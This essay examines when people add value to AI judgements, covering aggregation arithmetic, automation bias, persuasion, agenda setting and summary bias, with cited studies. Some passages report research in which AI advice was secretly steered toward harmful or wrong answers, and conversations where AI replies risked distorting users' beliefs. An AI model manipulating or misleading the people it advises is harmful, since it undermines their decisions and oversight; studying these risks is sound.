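*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a related distinction between how useful a source is alone and how much it adds to information someone already has. The paper applies this to an AI advising an expert, where an accurate AI may still add almost nothing. The same distinction applies to a crowd advising a machine. Tenants who have all read the same brochure may know a good deal about roofs, but their answers add nothing if the machine already has the brochure's information.

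### Why a bigger crowd stops helping

Rosenberg's remedy for falling behind machines is to connect more people, and at first a larger crowd does become more accurate. If each person's typical error is s, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the average of n people has a squared error of

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The second part shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first doesn't depend on n. Suppose each tenant is typically off by four years and r is 0.25. The average of ten people is off by 2.3 years, the average of 100 by 2.03, and the average of a million by 2.00. If their errors were unrelated, the average of 1,600 people would be off by only 0.1 years, making it more accurate than every machine in the table. Shared errors prevent this, and they arise because people read the same news and trust the same rules of thumb, and because none of the tenants has looked in the attic.

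Adding people also can't delay the point at which the crowd's weight reaches zero. Suppose each tenant's errors have a correlation of 0.1 with the machine's. Averaging removes the mistakes peculiar to each person but keeps those the whole crowd shares with the machine, so the crowd's correlation with the machine rises as its own error falls. The two changes cancel out exactly. When the machine is off by a year, one tenant should get a weight of about 0.04 and a hundred tenants a combined weight of 0.14, but the weight of one tenant or a million reaches zero when the machine's error falls to 0.4 years. To delay that point, the group needs people with information the machine lacks.

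Real groups do have some of this variety. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, cite research showing that people's decisions correlate more with other people's than with machines'. They propose having a person and a machine judge each case separately, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree, so at least one person always backs the final decision. In six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitics and criminal rearrest, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

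Its advantage over the machine alone disappears quickly, though. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time and everyone's mistakes are unrelated. With a machine that is right 85% of the time, the method is right about 91% of the time, which beats both the machine and a vote of three people (90%). Once the machine's accuracy passes 94%, it does better alone. At 99%, people still have real power over the result, but they mostly make it worse, and the human tiebreaker lowers accuracy to about 96%.

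### What happens when people and machines work together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the breakdown most relevant to the future. Combining people and AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two when people were better, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better.

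Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's follow-up, found much the same pattern with generative AI. It draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone but 0.35 lower than the better party. That loss would put the typical combination at about the 36th percentile of the better party's results.

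The second figure is less certain than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Picking the better of two noisy scores after the fact also slightly inflates that score, which biases the comparison against the combination. I² (the share of variation that reflects real differences between experiments) was about 94%, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular arrangement would perform. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the work, though the researchers rightly treat this as a hypothesis to test. The experiments are mostly about individuals using an AI, so they provide no direct evidence about groups.

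By the formula, a well-weighted mixture is never worse than its better part, because the crowd's weight can always be set to zero. These losses therefore show that people combined the two sources badly, by overruling good advice or following bad advice, not that they had nothing to add. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the scan. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, only slightly above the 74% for those without, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

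Doctors look more useful when software sets the weights. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined 40,762 diagnoses by doctors with the answers of five language models on 2,133 written cases. The doctors and models never saw each other's answers. The software learned from past cases how much weight to give each model and the doctors as a group, and it gave more weight to diagnoses ranked higher on a list. The five models together did better than 85% of the doctors, but adding doctors' diagnoses made the combined answer more accurate.

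This was because doctors and models missed different diagnoses. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and a single doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of those. A doctor could therefore have corrected the best model in about one case in ten. This is the best evidence here that a group of people can improve on a machine that is more accurate than most of them. But the models date from 2023 and early 2024. If a model missed only one diagnosis in twenty, doctors would have far fewer errors to correct, and the software would have to give their answers less weight to keep them from introducing errors in the other nineteen.

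A 2026 word-search experiment found that people improved results when they worked with an AI that was weaker than they were. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), chains of players tried to guess a hidden word such as "satellite", with each guess scored by how close its meaning was. Each player made ten guesses and passed the best one to the next. Chains that mixed people with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an average best score of 120, against 113 for people alone and 95 for the AI alone. The AI tended to settle on one cluster of meanings, and human guesses led it to try others. Mixing two different AI models helped much less. The experiment doesn't show whether people would still help an AI that was better than they were.

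### Forecasting, where machines have just caught up

Forecasting is a harder test because the answers don't exist yet and both people and AI systems have long records. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One system, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

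The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, however, so the benchmark has to adjust for the difficulty of questions they never saw. Good Judgment objects to this adjustment in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The firm sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and has planned a new human round. A separate problem affects the questions from prediction platforms, where forecasters receive the current market price (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). By August, 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had done worse than that price, and none had reliably beaten it. An AI's score on these questions therefore includes a crowd's judgement and doesn't cleanly measure what a machine can do without it.

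Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a more direct comparison between January and April 2026. It hid the forecasts of ten professional forecasters from the bots and compared their pooled answers with those of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bot team lost by 1.25 points, a gap well within the margin of error. A year earlier, it had lost by 20 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. Teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, but larger teams, which included weaker bots, did worse.

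Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI then won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, on 5 September. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. One man in Texas built the winner in under 150 hours. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions looked only about four months ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that experts still expected AI to trail top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how a new policy would affect crime. Groups often ask such questions when deciding what to do, so human forecasts may remain worth including there for longer.

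The formula implies that human forecasters are still useful when machines match their accuracy. Two equally accurate sources each deserve half the weight, whatever their correlation, and mixing them helps unless they make identical mistakes. The Metaculus analysis compares the two teams without merging them, so it doesn't show the size of the gain, which might be small. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) sets out the error patterns that guarantee a gain from collaboration, and finds that current models don't naturally produce them on real forecasting questions. Prompting the models to make different mistakes from people did little to help.

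Some people do seem to improve the answers of a machine that is far more accurate than they are. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports error scores of 14.7 for people forecasting alone, 4.6 for the best models and 3.5 for the market. One group of AI users, whom the paper calls Cyborgs, matched or beat the market, while two other groups did far worse. The Cyborgs stood out for intellectual humility, but this doesn't show that anyone could be trained to become one. They also worked as individuals, and an average of all the users would have hidden their contribution.

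In the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) found no benefit from adding human judgment to the best model's. They asked models, managers and investors to rank 30 Kickstarter projects by how much money each would raise. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.45 for the best investor's and 0.67 for the two combined. The researchers call this an "augmentation trap", in which a human check at the end makes a good machine's answer worse. If they weighted the two rankings equally, the loss came mostly from giving the investor's too much weight, since their figures imply that it should have been very roughly 5%. They also picked the best of about 20 models after seeing the results, which makes the model harder to beat than it would be in practice.

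The 346 managers in that study ranked the projects poorly overall, with a correlation of only 0.19. Yet their top five projects raised 85% of what the true top five did, against 50% for the best investor's picks. The crowd was therefore more useful for choosing five projects to back than for ranking them all. However, several models did about as well as the crowd at picking the top five, and using a model is far cheaper. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI firm needs ten minutes and a few dollars. An organisation could therefore stop asking people well before their forecasts stopped improving the answer.

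### What became of human-plus-engine chess

Machines have overtaken people more completely in chess than in forecasting. For some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person working with a chess engine could still beat an engine alone. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with a machine could matter more than playing strength. People hopeful about human-AI teams have repeated the story since.

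As chess engines improved, people contributed less. A player who overrules a modern engine's move is usually wrong. Correspondence chess still lets people use engines and think for days, but its top players draw nearly all their games. They contribute mainly by choosing openings and deciding which positions the engines should examine longest. The evidence comes more from tournaments and players' accounts than from controlled tests. The draws also make it hard to interpret, because if perfect play leads to a draw, nobody can improve on an engine that already draws.

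Chess also leaves out people's ability to discover facts the machine lacks. The whole position is on the board, so a player has nothing to find that the engine doesn't already have, whereas a tenant can climb into the attic and find a rotten beam. That gives her a large weight on one question until she types what she saw into the machine. The group would still need her as a witness, but it could use her reports without giving her any say in the decision.

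### Whether questions of value escape

The formula measures errors against a true answer. There is a fact about how long a roof will last, but not about whether the tenants should prefer a cheap roof to a durable one. If the question is what they want, their judgements help determine the answer, and a machine can't be more accurate than the judgements it is meant to match. Cui and Yasseri argue that AI can't be an ethical decision-maker because it lacks intentionality, care and responsibility. Even if they are right, a machine could still predict what people will decide, as the Habermas Machine's reward model does when it estimates how members will rank a statement.

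Such predictions are least reliable when a vote is close. Suppose a machine predicts each of 40 tenants' votes with 90% accuracy, and its errors are independent. If the tenants would split 30 to 10, it will almost certainly predict the right winner. If they would split 21 to 19, it predicts the right winner only about 57% of the time, a tie 19% of the time and the losing firm 24% of the time. A more accurate machine would make these errors less often, and one that was always right would produce the same winner as a ballot.

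Some questions that seem to be only about values are partly forecasts, and people's answers to that part also deserve less weight when a machine predicts better. A tenant who says she wants a roof garden is also predicting that she will use it. A machine with records of a thousand roof gardens might predict her satisfaction in five years better than she can. If so, her own prediction deserves a small weight, for the same reason her guess about the roof does. But she still decides whether satisfaction in five years is the right goal. She might want the garden for her children, or because she would rather live in a building that has one, even if she never goes up there.

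Predicting people's preferences also depends on people continuing to form them. A machine learns what tenants want from how they have voted and what they have said. If it replaced their votes for ten years, it would be extrapolating from what they wanted ten years earlier, and the association would have no recent votes to check its predictions against. Tenants also change their minds when they argue with each other, so a prediction made before a meeting may accurately describe views they would have dropped by the end of it. Questions of value are therefore an exception to the result, but only the part of them that remains once someone has separated out the forecasts.

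### What a weight near zero means for authority

Giving people's estimates a low weight doesn't give the machine the right to decide, for the reason Estlund gives in the boss objection. Tenants could accept the machine's estimate of the roof's life unchanged and still choose the other firm. But the low weight does defeat the argument that people should stay involved because they make the answer more accurate. When a question has a right answer and the machine is much better at finding it, anyone who wants people to decide needs a different reason. Rosenberg's case is vulnerable to this objection because the swarm studies never measured what the groups added to a current AI.

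A low weight also shows when participation has become a formality. At a weight of 0.013, if every tenant raised their estimate by ten years, the reported figure would rise by only about seven weeks. The association could truthfully say that it had consulted everyone and used all their answers, even though those answers had little effect. Blending the tenants' estimates with the machine's improves the result by only about six hours, so if the association wants the tenants to have power, it would do better to let the machine make the estimate alone and give the tenants a binding vote on what to do about it.

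People can still be useful in some cases even if their average weight is near zero. Tiwari and colleagues found that the best weights differed between sources of questions, and the best weight for people probably differs too. A crowd might deserve 1% of the weight on routine repairs but 40% on a kind of building that is new to the machine. The weights are calculated from past cases, so they don't account for failures that haven't happened yet, such as a supplier secretly tampering with the machine. People who could catch such a failure would be worth keeping even if they hadn't improved an answer for years.

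To learn whether people still improve the answer, a group has to keep collecting judgements that people make before they see the machine's answer. When Tiwari and colleagues showed their models the existing forecast first, the value the models added fell by about half. If people behave the same way, members of a group that shows everyone the machine's answer first will add very little. The group won't be able to tell whether they knew nothing or had stopped saying what they knew.

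## Whether people in a group judge for themselves once a machine has advised them

A group that shows its members the machine's answer first risks losing the main advantage of asking many people, which is that they make different mistakes. The French mathematician Condorcet showed how large that advantage can be in his jury theorem of 1785. When people vote between a right and a wrong option, adding voters pushes the majority's accuracy towards 100%, provided each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. That is why the majority vote in the sceptics' example was right about 98% of the time, though each of the 101 voters was right only 60% of the time.

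### How much copying a group can survive

Suppose some of those voters copy one machine's answer. Call the share who copy it d (the deferral rate), and let everyone else judge alone with accuracy p. When the machine is wrong, every copied vote is wrong too, so all the correct votes have to come from the remaining 1 − d of the group. The right answer usually wins only if

(1 − d)p > 1/2

which rearranges to

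d < 1 − 1/(2p)

If the other voters are right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), the limit is 0.17, so the majority can't usually correct the machine once more than about one voter in six copies it. The limit rises to 0.29 if the others are right 70% of the time and to 0.44 if they are right 90% of the time. The table shows what happens to the 101 voters when the machine is right 90% of the time.

| Voters who copy the machine | Group right when the machine is right | Group right when the machine is wrong | Group right overall |
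|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 99% | 93% | 99% |
| 10 | over 99% | 81% | 98% |
| 17 | over 99% | 49% | 95% |
| 30 | over 99% | 3% | 90% |
| 50 | over 99% | 0% | 90% |

Once half the voters copy the machine, the group is right exactly as often as the machine. The group's accuracy has then fallen from 98% to 90%, even though the machine that advised everyone is far more accurate than any one voter.

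A little copying helps, though. If errors are independent, the best weight for a source that is right a fraction q of the time is proportional to log(q/(1 − q)). By that formula, this machine should get about 5.4 times the weight of an ordinary voter, which is roughly what five copied votes give it.

The deferral limit is the point where people lose the power to overturn the machine's mistakes. Past it, the group's approval is almost no check on the machine, even if most members still think for themselves. Copying can still improve the group's answers past that point, since a group advised by a machine that is right 99% of the time would be more accurate if everyone copied it than if nobody did.

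Several assumptions behind this arithmetic fail in real groups. Voters share many of their mistakes, so 101 of them may be no more accurate than a much smaller number of independent voters. The cases the machine gets wrong may also be hard for people. If voters are right only 52% of the time on those cases, the limit falls below 4%, and if they are right less than half the time, the majority will usually be wrong even if nobody copies the advice. The formula also assumes that the advice has no effect on voters who don't copy it, which is doubtful if it comes with a persuasive argument.

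### Doctors who kept following a failing machine

Automation bias is older than chatbots. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites earlier mammogram research in which experienced physicians failed to overrule a computer's wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, published November 2026) reports a trial of whether doctors would notice an AI's advice getting worse. The researchers asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but its advice was right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten, and never in the last ten. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also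 came from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Each recording had only two possible answers, so in the last block they agreed with the AI's wrong answers 42% of the time. They would have misjudged some of the recordings without the AI, so not all of that agreement was deference. But in the last three blocks, assisted doctors did worse than unaided doctors. Only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

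Half the doctors had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then revise their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this method, called cognitive forcing, to help. But in the last block, these doctors were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 doctors in each group and large differences between individuals, chance would produce a gap that big about 9% of the time. The trial therefore gives no sign that judging first helps, and only weak evidence that it does harm.

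The doctors who judged first also became less confident in their own first answers as the trial went on, although those answers were no less accurate. The researchers tentatively suggest that the doctors took their disagreements with a supposedly excellent AI as evidence against their own judgment.

The trial tested individuals, but its figures show how much a majority vote would depend on each doctor's accuracy. If 101 doctors were each right 58% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right about 95% of the time. At 52%, it would be right only about 66% of the time. Real majorities would probably be right less often, because doctors who heard the same recording and read the same wrong advice would tend to make the same mistakes.

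Deliberately harmful advice may be harder still to resist. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians read written cases from neurocritical care. When the researchers had steered the AI's advice towards harm, the physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% without the steering. Only two physicians detected the manipulation. A majority vote among physicians given such advice would avoid the harmful choice only slightly more often than a coin flip would.

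### Cognitive surrender

People outside medicine follow wrong advice even more readily when they have asked for it. In three experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*) gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants could ask a chatbot for help, and hidden instructions made it give the tempting wrong answer about half the time.

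In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who could use it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it wasn't. They consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong and then followed it 79.8% of the time, so they deferred to it on about 42% of those puzzles. If 42% of a group deferred to a wrong chatbot, more than 86% of the others would have to be right for an outright majority to correct it.

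But a majority of these people would usually have been wrong without the chatbot. If 101 of them had voted independently at 45.8% accuracy, an outright majority would have been right about 20% of the time. With the chatbot, the majority would nearly always have been right or wrong along with it. A chatbot that was right 90% of the time would therefore have raised the group's accuracy from about 20% to about 90%, so heavy deference can help a group a lot on questions most people get wrong.

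Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, where someone deliberately delegates a task, such as long division to a calculator. Their data can't fully separate the two, because someone who knew that chatbots usually solve such puzzles, and sensibly decided not to check, would have copied the same wrong answers. A more worrying finding is that people with access to the chatbot were nearly 12 percentage points more confident than people without it, even though about half its answers were wrong. Confident members are less likely to ask the group for help.

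Time pressure, which is common in online votes, made people less accurate but no more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit cut the accuracy of people working without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. People followed its wrong answers 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it.

Advice can also turn people who would have abstained into voters. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who saw AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the researchers rewarded accuracy and the advice was almost always wrong. The study tested individuals, but the effect could matter a lot in a vote. Suppose ten of 40 tenants know that a roofing firm does bad work and the other 30 know nothing about it. If those 30 abstain, the firm loses ten votes to none. If an AI recommends the firm and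 only 11 of the 30 vote for it, the firm wins 11 to ten, even though everyone who knew about its work still voted against it. The paper leaves open whether the effect would be as strong with advice that is usually right.

### Deference on questions of value

When a question has no right answer, researchers can't measure deference by counting copied mistakes. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, instead looks for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users hand the AI a moral judgement or a decision that depends on their own values. In one of its examples, someone who values a forest is short of time, so she lets an AI draft her comment on a plan to clear it. The comment doesn't express her view, so the council doesn't learn what she wants even though she took part in the consultation.

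The most common severe problem was severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some people asked for word-for-word messages to send to a partner, and some who sent them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Among conversations on which users gave feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of user who gives feedback may have changed.

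Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote it. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what users did after a conversation ended. They accept that deferring to someone isn't always disempowering, since an adult may have good reasons to let another person lead. A tenant who lists her priorities and asks a chatbot which firm fits them best is still voting for what she wants.

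The low rate of severe cases is reassuring about individuals but less so about votes, because slight pushes in the same direction can add up, as they did in Mitelut and colleagues' simulation. If 10,000 residents would have split 5,100 to 4,900, the result flips when 101 voters switch from the larger side to the smaller. The study of Claude doesn't show that Claude pushes voters in any direction. Finding out would require comparing the votes of people who consulted it with those of people who didn't.

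The researchers also tested whether ordinary training would discourage these conversations. Developers often train a chatbot by rewarding it with a preference model, which predicts which replies people would favour. Even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. Groups therefore can't assume that training a chatbot to please users has removed the problem.

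### When the machine argues its case

A voter who finds an AI's argument convincing has thought about the question and would describe the conclusion as her own, unlike one who copies the AI's answer without reading it. But if the same argument persuades thousands of people, it can spread one mistake through the group just as copying does.

AI systems have become very good at persuasion. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are the more telling result because people gave money rather than just reporting a different opinion.

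Persuasion lowers the deferral limit by making the voters who don't copy the AI less accurate. If an AI's argument for a wrong answer cuts their accuracy from 60% to 55%, the limit falls from one voter in six to one in eleven. The actual drop may be larger than 5 points, since about half of the judges in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment gave up a right answer after a single AI adviser argued against it.

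The same persuasive ability could help people if the AI argued for the truth, but a group can't count on that because whoever writes the AI's instructions decides what it argues for.

### Whether discussion corrects a shared mistake

Discussion should help a group catch a machine's mistake if one member can prove the answer wrong. Suppose five people discuss a puzzle after hearing an AI's wrong answer, and each has a one in five chance of seeing the error, close to the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants overrode the chatbot. The chance that at least one of them sees it is 67%. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, that person can show the others that 10p and £1.10 add up to £1.20, and the group will probably accept the correction.

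If nobody can prove the answer and the group follows its majority, at least three of the five people have to see the error, and the chance of that is only 6%. The question of whether a roofing firm will still be in business in ten years is much closer to this case. Discussion should therefore correct machines best when the answer can be checked, although people can often check such answers alone.

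Experiments on groups suggest that discussion can increase reliance on AI. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals with groups that used an AI to judge whether defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether or not it was right. But groups were more confident than individuals when they did overturn its mistakes, so discussion may strengthen a correction once someone has made one. The study tested only one task with an older kind of AI, so its findings may not hold in a tenants' meeting.

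In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), the same team gave groups a second AI, a chatbot that argued against the first AI's recommendation. They found some evidence that groups relied on the first AI more appropriately when they had this chatbot. This fits the results on AI debate, where an opposing argument limited the damage from a misleading adviser. However, a devil's advocate that objects to every recommendation doesn't help members tell which ones are bad. If the first AI were right 99% of the time, 99 of every 100 objections would be to sound advice, and members might well learn to ignore them.

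### Judging before the advice arrives

The evidence on making people judge first is mixed. Judging first didn't help the doctors who listened to heart sounds, but Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which both laypeople and clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when they read a language model's explanation first.

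A group can record and use both the first judgements its members make and their revised ones, whereas a lone doctor has to settle on one answer, so her revised answer replaces her first. In the heart-sound trial, unaided first answers were more accurate than assisted ones in all three blocks where the AI was right 60% of the time or less. A system that kept the first answers would have preserved accurate judgements, some of which were lost in revision.

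A group can vote before and after reading the machine's advice and compare the results. Counting only the first vote would be a mistake, since the group would then get no benefit from a good machine. Say tenants vote 26 to 14 for firm A, read the AI's advice, and then vote 25 to 15 for firm B. At least 11 people have changed their minds, and the tenants' association can ask them why before it signs anything. The second vote is probably better if they point to a fact they hadn't known, such as a lawsuit against firm A, but the first deserves more weight if they say only that the AI seemed sure.

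Unaided first votes are harder to arrange when everyone has a chatbot on their phone. Shaw and Nave's participants consulted theirs on more than half the puzzles, even though they were free to ignore it. A group that wants unaided votes may have to announce the options in the room and collect the votes before anyone has time to consult a chatbot.

### Varied advisers and a higher bar for approval

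Giving members different AI advisers should help because the advisers' mistakes can cancel out. If 51 of the 101 voters from the earlier example copy one machine that is right 90% of the time, the group is also right 90% of the time. If those 51 are instead split equally among three equally accurate machines that err independently, the group is right about 98% of the time. Usually at most one machine is wrong, and the other voters can easily outvote those who copied it.

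The gain depends on how many errors the machines share. If half of each machine's errors come from a failure that hits all three at once, the group is right about 94% of the time. If the machines share every error, as they would if the group bought the same model under three brand names, it is back to 90%. A group could test for shared errors by giving the machines old questions with known answers and checking how often they get the same ones wrong.

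Requiring a two-thirds majority for approval can also protect a group from a machine's bad proposals. With voters who are right 60% of the time, it raises the deferral limit from 17% to 44%. But good proposals then need two-thirds as well, and these voters usually won't approve one by that margin unless more than 17% of them copy the machine. The rule therefore works well only when the deferral rate is between 17% and 44%, so a group would need some idea of its own rate before choosing the rule.

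### Rewarding people who disagree

Pay and immediate feedback make people better at rejecting bad advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They overrode the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants without pay or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they weren't simply rejecting more advice of every kind.

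This is the strongest result for any of these remedies. But even with pay and feedback, people got only 45.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, so an outright majority would still usually have been wrong. The experiment combined pay with feedback, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Immediate feedback is also possible only when someone already knows the answer, and groups rarely vote on such questions.

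People paid for accuracy also have less reason to check a machine's answers as it improves. If the machine is right 99 times in 100 and each correct answer pays 20 cents, someone who copies every answer would earn $19.80. Checking all 100 could earn them at most 20 cents more.

A group could instead reward correct dissent directly. Suppose it paid £9 to a member who rejected the machine's answer and turned out to be right, and charged £1 to one who turned out to be wrong. Objecting would then be worthwhile for anyone who thought the machine was more than 10% likely to be wrong. The group could raise or lower that threshold by changing the two amounts. It would eventually have to learn the right answer, so the scheme could work for a forecast of repair costs but not for a choice between a cheap roof and a durable one.

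Some institutions may be moving in the opposite direction. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who expects a court to hold her disagreement against her has a reason to follow the AI even when she thinks it is wrong. Members of a hospital committee could feel the same pressure if the minutes recorded who voted against the AI. A secret ballot would protect them, but then the committee couldn't reward members who were right to object.

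## Whether framing, summarising and speaking for people shifts the decision to machines

A secret ballot protects tenants who disagree with a machine, but it doesn't help them if the roof they want isn't on the ballot. A machine can change the result by drafting the options, summarising what people said or speaking for them, even if every voter thinks for herself.

### How a proposer can win a free vote

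Agenda power is much older than AI. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes a body, such as a school board, that wants to spend as much as possible and has the sole right to propose a budget. Voters can only accept or reject its proposal. If they reject it, a fallback set in advance by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget.

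Suppose the tenants are voting on how much each flat will pay for the roof, in thousands of pounds. The median tenant, who stands in the middle if they line up by how much they want to spend, wants 4. The proposer wants 10. If the vote fails, nobody pays anything and the roof keeps leaking. The median tenant judges each outcome by its distance from 4, so she will accept anything up to 8, which is no further from 4 than 0 is. The proposer asks for 8 and gets it. With a fallback of q, where q is below 4, the most it can get is

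4 + (4 − q) = 8 − q

so if the fallback were 3, it would get only 5.

The vote limits what the proposer can get, because the tenants would have rejected 9. The result also depends on what the tenants want, since the proposer would have got only 6 if the median tenant had wanted 3. Yet the median tenant ends up no better off than if the roof had been left leaking.

Romer and Rosenthal point out that voters can therefore do better when the proposer is allowed to spend some money without asking them. If the building's manager could spend 3 on basic repairs without a vote, the fallback would improve and the tenants would pay 5 instead of 8. Requiring human approval for everything can leave people worse off if the only alternative to a machine's plan is no plan.

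The model assumes that the proposer knows what voters want, but a human committee usually has to guess. Suppose the committee thinks the median tenant is equally likely to want 3, 4 or 5. Asking for 6 is sure to succeed, while asking for 8 succeeds two times in three and brings in 5.3 on average, so the committee asks for 6. A machine that could predict her wish exactly would ask for 6, 8 or 10, depending on what she wants, and get 8 on average. Software that predicts how people will rank a draft, as the Habermas Machine's does, could therefore help a proposer take more from them.

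A machine need not favour 10 unless its supplier or training gave it a reason to. But one that had learned only to win approval could err in the other direction, by proposing too little. Every tenant who wants to pay more than £500 prefers £1,000 to nothing, so a proposal of £1,000 would pass almost unanimously, even though most of them want a better roof than that would buy.

In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Its result depends heavily on the proposer having no rivals. If any tenant could add an option, someone could propose 4, which would beat 8 in a head-to-head vote. Lupia (1992) studies voters who know less about a new proposal than about the status quo and are unsure what its proposer wants. Credible endorsements matter to such voters, so a tenant who doesn't understand the machine's plan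 could ask a builder she trusts.

### Steering a discussion

A machine can also shift a result without controlling the ballot. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people, in groups of three, divide donations among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. Each group held three five-minute text discussions, most of them with an AI facilitator.

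The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they changed the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt more included, although the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal. They also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where facilitators influenced the result.

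The shifts come from an exploratory analysis of nine charities and several kinds of facilitator, and the largest of many differences usually overstates the real effect. Still, the finding is a reason not to judge a facilitator by how much people like it. A group that met only once could not notice a shift of five points.

### What AI summaries leave out

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested whether summaries represent common and unusual opinions equally well. The 2025 study collected 1,000 Americans' views on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives, and asked each person whether their opinion differed from most people's. Language models summarised the answers, and a separate program scored how well each summary captured each person's opinion, from 0 to 1.

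Every model's summaries captured self-described minority opinions less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The tariff gap is considerable, since the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only about 0.07 in overall quality. Most models' summaries also captured answers less well when software had identified their content as unusual. Random groups of the same size showed almost no gap, so small group size alone doesn't explain these results.

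The people who thought their opinion was unusual hardly overlapped with those whose opinion actually was. The first group often held a common view tentatively, while someone who linked tariffs to conversations about race didn't think of that as unusual. A council therefore can't protect minority views just by asking people whether they feel they are in the minority.

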